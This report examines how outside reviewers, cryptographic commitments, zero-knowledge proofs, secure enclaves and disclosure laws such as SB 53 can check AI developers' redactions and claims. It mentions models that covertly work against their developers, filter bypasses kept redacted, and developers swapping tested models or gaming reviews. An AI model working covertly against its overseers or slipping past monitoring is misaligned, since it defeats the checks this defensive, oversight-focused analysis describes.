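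The footnote in the Hugging Face report suggests that readers should give criticism from a reviewer more weight than a reviewer's silence. A reviewer who wants to be invited back will sometimes withhold deserved criticism but will rarely criticise a company unfairly. Suppose that such a reviewer criticises a company 60% of the time when it has done something wrong and 5% of the time when it has not, and that a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the company did wrong. Criticism should then raise that probability to 92%, but silence should lower it only to 30%. So METR's statement that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as ETV Bharat quotes it, deserves a lot of weight. METR's redaction summary contains no complaint about Anthropic's reason, but this is much weaker evidence that the reason was good.

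## Who chooses the reviewer, what the reviewer sees and who controls publication

Anthropic was able to redact most of the best evidence from METR's November report because METR had agreed to let it. A developer and a reviewer settle such terms before a review begins, and the terms largely determine whether the review can expose a false security justification. Seven conditions matter most.

| Condition | How a review fails without it |
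|---|---|
| The developer does not choose the reviewer alone | The developer picks someone lenient, or someone who does not know the subject |
| The reviewer's income does not depend on the findings | The reviewer softens criticism to keep the client |
| The reviewer sees what the developer's own risk staff see | The reviewer can judge only the evidence that the developer selected |
| Employees can talk to the reviewer in private | People who know what is missing keep quiet |
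| The reviewer decides what to publish | The public sees only the favourable reviews |
| The reviewer can dispute redactions in public | The developer labels an embarrassing result "security" and nobody contradicts it |
| The developer cannot punish the reviewer or its sources | Reviewers and employees censor themselves |

Each condition achieves little without the others. A developer that controls everything the reviewer sees can withhold unfavorable evidence, even if the reviewer is free to publish anything. Giving the reviewer full access also does little to inform the public if the developer then edits the report.

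### Choosing and paying the reviewer

AI companies currently choose who reviews them. To stop them from shopping for lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for every review. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and would impose a waiting period on people who move between AI companies and auditors.

In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator is an outside organization whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Faculty may do rigorous work, but Accenture could lose other business if the report is harsh. Arthur Andersen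 had a similar conflict of interest when it approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed, because it earned more from selling Enron other services than from auditing it.

Relying on donations, as METR does, avoids that conflict. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that evaluators are close to the industry through their donors and through staff who move between the two. Among the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, for example, he found one whose head had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's standard for independence, AEF-1. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold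 undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the company will invite it back.

These ties do not show that any evaluator changed a finding. A strict ban on former employees would exclude many people who understand frontier models best. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind and has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because METR and Redwood admitted that a similar worry affected how they wrote their report on the Hugging Face incident.

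Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, set up by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An evaluator would then depend less on any single company for money. It would still depend on each company for access, and on the industry as a whole for money unless someone outside the industry controlled the fund.

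### The argument over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The evaluators set out their own demands on 18 September in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid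 one-on-one conversations with staff, and a direct line to the company's board. They should also have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue after an unflattering report.

The letter allows redactions, through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It names no one to decide whether a passage falls into one of these categories. Anthropic could probably have defended many of its November redactions as protecting intellectual property, so the letter's terms might not have prevented them.

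In private, Anthropic and OpenAI had been asking for much more control than their public statements suggested. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed, according to one person.

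Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before had control over their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

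These replies do not refute much of the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports. OpenAI distinguished approving a report from redacting it, but almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a broad right to redact could give a company nearly as much control as a right to approve. Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent.

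The companies have reason to worry about leaks, since the same few evaluators also work with their rivals. But the precautions discussed would weaken the reviews. One was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make it hard for anyone to speak to the evaluators in confidence. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, METR could hardly have studied four companies at once, as it did in early 2026, and evaluators would find it harder to learn whether a "secret" method was already common among developers.

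On 14 October, METR published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk of losing control of AI. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. That month, METR also said outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

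In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that even a well-placed reviewer is a poor substitute for published evidence. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. AI evaluators lack the agreed methods that let accountants certify accounts in private, so their verdicts depend heavily on judgement, and other experts need the evidence to challenge that judgement.

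### Anthropic's three tiers

The day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that it had embedded six METR employees and was creating three tiers of access, which Reuters described.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge |
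| Third | Close to what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

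On paper, these terms come close to what the open letter asked for. If the categories are as narrow as the news reports suggest, Anthropic can no longer remove a fact just because it might help a rival. METR's heavily redacted report in November came under older terms, so it does not show how well the new ones work.

The reports conflict on whether METR can see everything that Anthropic may redact. An early version of the Reuters story, carried by CNA, lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as information Anthropic may redact. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch article, does the same. But the fuller Reuters story says customer data, privileged information and model architecture will remain "off limits" to METR.

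This matters most for architecture, which developers withhold for both security and commercial reasons. METR can judge whether those reasons are good if it can read about the architecture, even if it can't publish what it reads. Without that access, no outside reviewer at Anthropic can judge them. The open letter accepts limits on access only to protect the data of customers and other third parties, so keeping METR away from the architecture would fall short of the letter's demands. METR could show whether it has this access by listing, in its first report under the new terms, what Anthropic did not let it see.

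SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the most relevant expertise for many security justifications, but it is in the lowest tier of evaluators. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR has said that it lacks expertise in those weapons, so readers need SecureBio to tell them whether Anthropic's redactions in that chapter are justified. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A final check is sensible when a report might contain hazardous details, but a right to redact only those details would be enough. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review.

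### OpenAI's assessors and who may talk to them

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In principles published later that month, OpenAI more cautiously promised access in proportion to the task and within legal, security and intellectual property limits, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would see some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the review teams.

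Apollo, which tests whether models would covertly work against their developers, has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't redact anything merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

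The rules on interviews are much tighter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

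Even when an approved employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But suppose an engineer knows that a passage marked "security" really describes a failed test. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer in advance, the company will learn of the contact before Apollo hears the details. The engineer would have good reason to keep quiet, especially since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over how they handled sensitive information.

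OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

The other agreements are narrow too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that Transluce's first assessment will last only six weeks and that Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The public has no other way to check those models. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), though OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

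### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's position with that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Both work on the premises and see internal records, but bank examiners have legal authority. Although a bank can influence which agency regulates it through the type of charter it holds, it cannot make the examiners leave, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can publish criticism but not order changes. The comparison understates METR's role in one way, because bank examiners' reports normally stay confidential, while METR writes for the public.

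Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. He expects six people with an employee's access to leave important things unreviewed because they have so many documents to read. The same article quoted a security specialist who called the arrangement the best news of the week.

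Whether six people are enough depends on the job. A small team can read every redacted passage in a risk report and judge the reasons for each redaction, as METR did in 2025. Finding out what the company left out of the report means searching all of the company's records, and Krell is surely right that six people are too few for that. Rotating the evaluators would keep them from growing too close to the staff they assess, but it would be difficult because few people are qualified to replace the first six.

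AI can read some of the material for reviewers, but not yet reliably. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped review the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the AI agents reading the incident's transcripts often produced output that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about model development. A bank has to take its examiners' findings seriously because the regulator can act on them, but an AI company can disregard a critical report unless its board, its customers or the government object.

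### What the White House Accord requires

The US government has asked for outside review but has not set rules for it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

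The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator check it too, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Reuters adds that the accord does not specify how companies should conduct the reviews. Each company can therefore choose its own reviewer and negotiate the reviewer's access. The reports go to the board, so a company could apparently meet its commitment without publishing anything.

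The accord also asks outside reviewers to check whether safeguards work, not whether a company has good reasons for withholding information. A company could comply in full without letting anyone read what it had redacted. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, and it shows how little the accord demands, since those agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised.

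### How much assurance current reviews give

Reviews differ so much in access and scope that readers need to know how much confidence each deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
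| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Several evaluators, including people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, helped write the paper, so they helped design a scale that readers might use to rate their work. The scale is still useful because it separates the quality of the evaluators from the quality of their evidence, so even excellent researchers are at AAL-1 if they see only what a company gives them.

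Most current reviews seem to be at that level. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a report, Transluce is examining one set of OpenAI's tests, and METR's work at OpenAI starts with a single training run. METR's team at Anthropic has enough access and a broad enough remit to reach AAL-2. Its November assessment fell between the two levels because METR saw a lot of private information but relied on two Anthropic researchers to collect and analyse much of it.

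No current review comes near AAL-4. METR acknowledged in its 2025 pilot that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Current reviews can catch mistakes, exaggerations and weak arguments by a basically honest company, as METR's have done. But a company that set out to hide an embarrassing result behind a false security justification could keep the evidence from the reviewers, who might never know it existed.

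Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research that would make the two highest levels possible. They also want policymakers to create a body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They suggest that when information is too sensitive even for an auditor to see, an AI system could analyse it and pass on only a summary or the results.

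## Cryptographic and hardware methods for proving a claim without revealing the secret

METR's readers have to trust METR, which has to trust that Anthropic showed it the right documents. Cryptography and specialised hardware can replace some of that trust with proof. A developer can use them to prove that a secret document has not changed since the developer published a code computed from it, or that a secret model earned a particular test score. The developer can also let an evaluator run a secret test on a secret model.

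### Committing to a document

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. Anyone with the file can compute the code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to find two files with the same code. To make a cryptographic commitment, a developer adds a long random number to a document and publishes the hash of the two together. The developer later reveals the document and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

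In a toy version, a developer commits to a score of 62 on a test of dangerous capabilities. It picks the random number 417, appends it to the score to make 62417, squares that to get 3,895,881,889, and publishes the fourth to seventh digits, 5881. If it later claims that the score was 71, readers will square 71417, get 5,100,387,889, and find 0387 instead of 5881.

The random number stops anyone from finding the score by hashing all 101 possible scores and seeing which one matches. The toy code is far too short because the developer could try longer random numbers until a score of 71 also gave 5881. SHA-3-512, a real hash function, has more than 10¹⁵⁴ possible codes.

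A developer could publish a hash of each unredacted risk report alongside the redacted version. A judge or second reviewer who later obtained the full report could use the hash to check that it was the text the first reviewer had read, so the developer could not change the report without detection.

### Anthropic's commitments to undisclosed flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic published hashes of documents about some of the unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos had found. Carlini and colleagues listed 15 hashes of reports and attack programs, including two attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. They also noted that the hashes did not prove anything about the contents of the files, which could be empty.

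In April, readers learned only that Anthropic had 15 files. Readers get evidence of a flaw when Anthropic publishes a file that matches its hash and experts confirm that the flaw is real. Until then, the hash mainly stops Anthropic from taking credit for a flaw it learned about later.

Anthropic has since extended the practice to its public ledger of flaws, which listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers a document with the flaw's location, its severity ratings, the steps to reproduce it and a further hash of the attack program. When the disclosure period for a flaw ends, Anthropic normally publishes the document so that anyone can check it against the hash. It has completed this procedure for many flaws. Unlike the textbook version, Anthropic's list of the document's contents includes no random number. This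 matters little for a long technical report, because nobody could guess its exact wording, but it would matter a lot for a test score, which could be found by hashing each possible score.

The dates are less reliable than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can rely only on the date when someone independent first saved a copy of the ledger. Reliable dates would help settle who found a flaw first. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* mentions a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

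A developer could also cheat by committing to many guesses and revealing only the ones that prove right. Anthropic's rules make this visible by requiring it to keep every hash and mark the withdrawn ones. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the public never sees the document. Many withdrawals are probably innocent, since any edit to a finding's details produces a new hash and a new entry.

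A commitment is also of little use if the developer can delay revealing the document. Three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity counted ten undisclosed findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit. He found the policy unclear because Anthropic promised details in one passage after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, but said in another that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described in April, though Anthropic had added it by November.

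### Proving a test score

A commitment to a score shows that the developer has not changed it, but the score could have been false from the start. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the model really earned it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated this for several kinds of model, using a compact type of proof. For a new test, the procedure would be:

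1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The evaluator publishes the questions.
3. The developer runs the model on the questions and computes the score.
4. The developer generates a proof that the committed weights gave these answers and that the answers earn this score.
5. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

The order matters. A developer that saw the questions before committing could train a special version of the model on them.

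The proof relies on polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can have the same value at no more than 1,000 points. The developer translates the model's calculations into polynomials that match only if every step is correct. If the checker compares them at a point picked at random from 10³⁷ possibilities, a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. The checker can therefore make a few such comparisons instead of repeating billions of calculations. The developer also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that no one can learn anything about the weights from the values it reveals.

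These proofs used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) describes a much faster system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Largest model | Time or cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
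| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-weight model | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active for each token | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single graphics processor. With Sable, proving the results of a test with 1,000 questions, each 4,096 tokens long including its answer, would cost $64 and take about 26 hours. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse a proof for a short written test.

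Sable is unsuitable for secret models, however. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only the single most likely next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. FlashProve can check every token of a longer answer, but against a looser standard. Its commitment to the weights also supports only a limited number of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that removes this limit.

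Results from tests of hacking ability are harder to prove. The model may take thousands of steps and use other software, and a proof of the model's calculations does not show that the other software behaved as reported.

The model in the proof can also differ from the model on sale. Ordinary AI calculations involve rounding, and the results vary slightly with the hardware and the order of the additions. Sable avoids this variation by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. With one 32-billion-weight model, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. With two others, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 points of the original on two standard tests. That is close enough for most purposes, but if a developer sells the original, the proof still covers only the whole-number version.

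Some checks need less computation but require the developer to reveal some information. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a scheme in which the developer commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but checking a single path tests only part of the calculation.

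Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of up to 131 seconds for models of up to 13 billion weights, but for a sample of 512 tokens, while frontier developers train on trillions. For now, a developer can't use this method to prove much about how it trained a frontier model.

### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

Even a perfect proof of a test score does not help customers if the developer sells them a different model. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have an incentive to swap versions, because the version that does best in a safety test may be less useful to customers. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows which tests are under way and controls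 the model throughout.

Customers can rarely tell from a model's answers whether the provider has substituted another model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish models from cheaper versions with less precise weights. Their text classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although classifiers in earlier research had reached 98% when the models were entirely different. A statistical comparison of a larger model's outputs also failed when the provider used the cheaper version for only 20% of requests, flagging that provider about as often as it would an honest one.

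A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking a model to identify itself fails because the provider can instruct it to give another name. The probabilities a model assigns to each token are better evidence, but some companies don't release them. Anthropic released none when Cai and colleagues compared providers in March 2025.

Commitments offer a stronger check. The developer would use the same commitment to the weights when proving the test score and when proving replies to customers. Proving a reply with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it, but the developer need not prove every reply. It could commit to each reply when sending it, and an auditor could later pick 20 at random and ask for proofs. A developer that had used a cheaper model for 20% of replies would escape detection only if all 20 were genuine, which has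 a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. At Sable's price, the 20 proofs would cost $1.28.

The proof would also have to cover the software around the model. Claude Fable 5, for example, passes some requests to a weaker model. A developer could weaken the filter that selects those requests and still prove that it used the tested weights.

Until such proofs are routine, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identification number, so that evaluators and customers can check whether they have the same version. A developer could do this now without revealing anything about the model. The numbers would help catch accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest developer could give two different models the same number.

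### Running a secret test on a secret model

In the proofs that South and colleagues describe, the developer sees the whole test. But evaluators often want to keep hazardous questions secret and keep all their questions out of training data. Bucknall and colleagues call this the problem of mutual privacy, in which each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

The usual arrangement protects only the developer, because the evaluator sends questions to the developer's servers and has to trust the company not to keep them. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions because they did not want to expose their fully private set to a company's servers. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues knew of no method that could prove a developer was not recording an evaluator's questions.

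A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A test would work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the test and outputs only the score.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a certificate containing the program's hash.
3. Both sides check that the hash matches the program they approved.
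4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, each with a key that only the enclave can use.
5. The program runs the model on the questions, outputs the score and deletes everything else.

A 2024 trial by Andrew Trask and others showed that this can work on a small scale. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it handled only simple benchmark tests, and the evaluator had to see the model's architecture, though not its weights. Architecture is one of the details developers most want to hide, so a commercial version would need to remove that requirement.

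Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but both sides have to trust the chip. A flaw left by its maker could expose the developer's weights or let someone forge the certificate. If the program outputs only a score, the evaluator also can't investigate a surprising result. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest using a neutral intermediary, who would see both sides' secrets and pass on only what each side needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control.

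Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can also make an audit less effective. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic staff said they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators better access and information, and that independence may be worth some lost efficiency.

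Fixed questions are also a limited way to examine a model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, want evaluators to inspect a model's internal activity and retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. They describe letting evaluators run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights, and would secure this access with enclaves, strict visiting rules, and legal agreements. They thought evaluation on the developer's premises was the best format but not yet feasible. Anthropic's decision to give METR's staff desks and laptops suggests that the main obstacle was companies' unwillingness.

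### The nuclear precedent

Arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle nuclear warheads, inspectors have to confirm that each warhead is real without learning its design, which could help others build one.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that measure an object's radiation behind an "information barrier" and show the inspector only a green or red light. As with an enclave, both sides have to trust the device. The host country may worry that it leaks secrets, and the inspectors may worry that the host has rigged the light.

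In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify warheads without relying on secret electronics. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a set of detectors, where each neutron can leave a bubble. Suppose a real warhead would produce 300 bubbles in one detector. The host secretly puts 700 bubbles in it beforehand, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,000. The host prepares every detector to reach the same total, so the inspectors of a real warhead see 1,000 in each and learn nothing about its design. A dummy that produced 450 bubbles in the first detector would bring its total to 1,150.

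The host could cheat by preparing the detectors to suit a dummy. So it must prepare two sets, one for the object and one for a reference warhead that the inspectors trust, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. The inspectors then choose at random which set to use on which item. A host that has prepared one set for a dummy has a 1 in 2 chance of being caught in each round, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection through ten rounds. Researchers have since tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes, which is a long way from inspecting real warheads.

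The inspectors' random choice applies directly to AI, where it serves the same purpose as the random point in a zero-knowledge proof and the random sample of replies. Comparison with a trusted reference also applies, and works better with software because changing a single weight changes the hash. An auditor could therefore compare hashes to confirm that a deployed model is identical to the tested one without learning anything else about either.

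Two differences make verification harder for AI models than for warheads. A developer can copy a model far more easily than a country can build a second warhead, so finding one compliant copy is little evidence that the others comply. The two sides of an arms treaty also already agree that publishing warhead designs would be dangerous, so inspectors only have to identify the object. A reviewer of an AI company's secrets has to judge whether the secrecy is justified, and has no reference example of information that is dangerous to disclose.

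### Checks on computing hardware between states

Governments that sign an agreement on AI would have even less reason to trust each other than a company and its evaluator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two checks. Each state would check that the others have described their declared computing work accurately, and that they have not left out any large-scale work. The second check would involve accounting for the capacity of known data centres and searching for hidden ones.

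Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices that either intercept the data passing between chips or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve several hard problems. One such problem is that a state might not trust chips made by its rival's suppliers.

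*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such device, which would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An inspector could later demand the data behind any hash, and a secure facility would examine the data without exposing them. The design passively splits the light in the fibre-optic cables, so neither side has to trust a processor the other has made. It also includes a gateway to block hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of the data. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

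Accounting for computing work could also help within companies, where reviewers cannot easily discover what a developer left out. A developer that ran a dangerous-capability test 50 times and reported only the three most convenient results would have to explain the other 47 runs. The accounting would need to be much finer than Baker and colleagues envision, since they are concerned with thousands of chips running for months.

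### What a proof could show about a redacted page

In the example of the redacted page on how to get past a model's nerve agent filter, the developer could publish a hash of the original page to prove later that the text had not changed. In principle, it could also prove in zero knowledge that a secret prompt gets the committed model, with its filter on, to write an answer that a published grading program classes as nerve agent instructions. That would be good evidence that the developer knows a working method, without revealing the prompt to anyone outside.

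The proof would not show that the redacted page contains the method unless it also tied the prompt to the page's hash. Even then, most of the five-part test for a security justification would still need to be checked. The grading program might accept instructions that no chemist could follow. A proof about a calculation also cannot establish whether the method is already public, who could use it or what defenders lose by not seeing it. Experts have to judge those questions from other evidence.

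Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for treaties. Even if states could verify beyond doubt that a model scored below an agreed limit on a risk test, they would still need a separate analysis of whether the limit addresses the danger. Likewise, a hash could have proved that nobody altered the answers to Anthropic's staff survey on automating research, but the answer options would still have been too coarse to be informative.

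## What disclosure laws let developers redact and who can contest it

Outside reviews and cryptographic proofs both depend on the developer's cooperation, but a law can make a developer publish information it would rather keep secret. California, New York and the European Union have each passed such a law covering the most capable models, and all three laws let developers keep some details from the public. As of December 2026, the Californian and European rules are in force, New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Congress has not passed a federal equivalent.

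### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

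The company may make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

The act gives nobody outside the company a right to read the redacted text. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. But the summary need not include what the company redacted elsewhere, and the public cannot get it through a records request. The act also doesn't require the company to publish a hash of the text it keeps, so an official who obtained the text years later would have to trust that nobody had changed it.

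The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. An unnecessary redaction arguably makes a document non-compliant. A false reason for a redaction might count as a misleading statement, though the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

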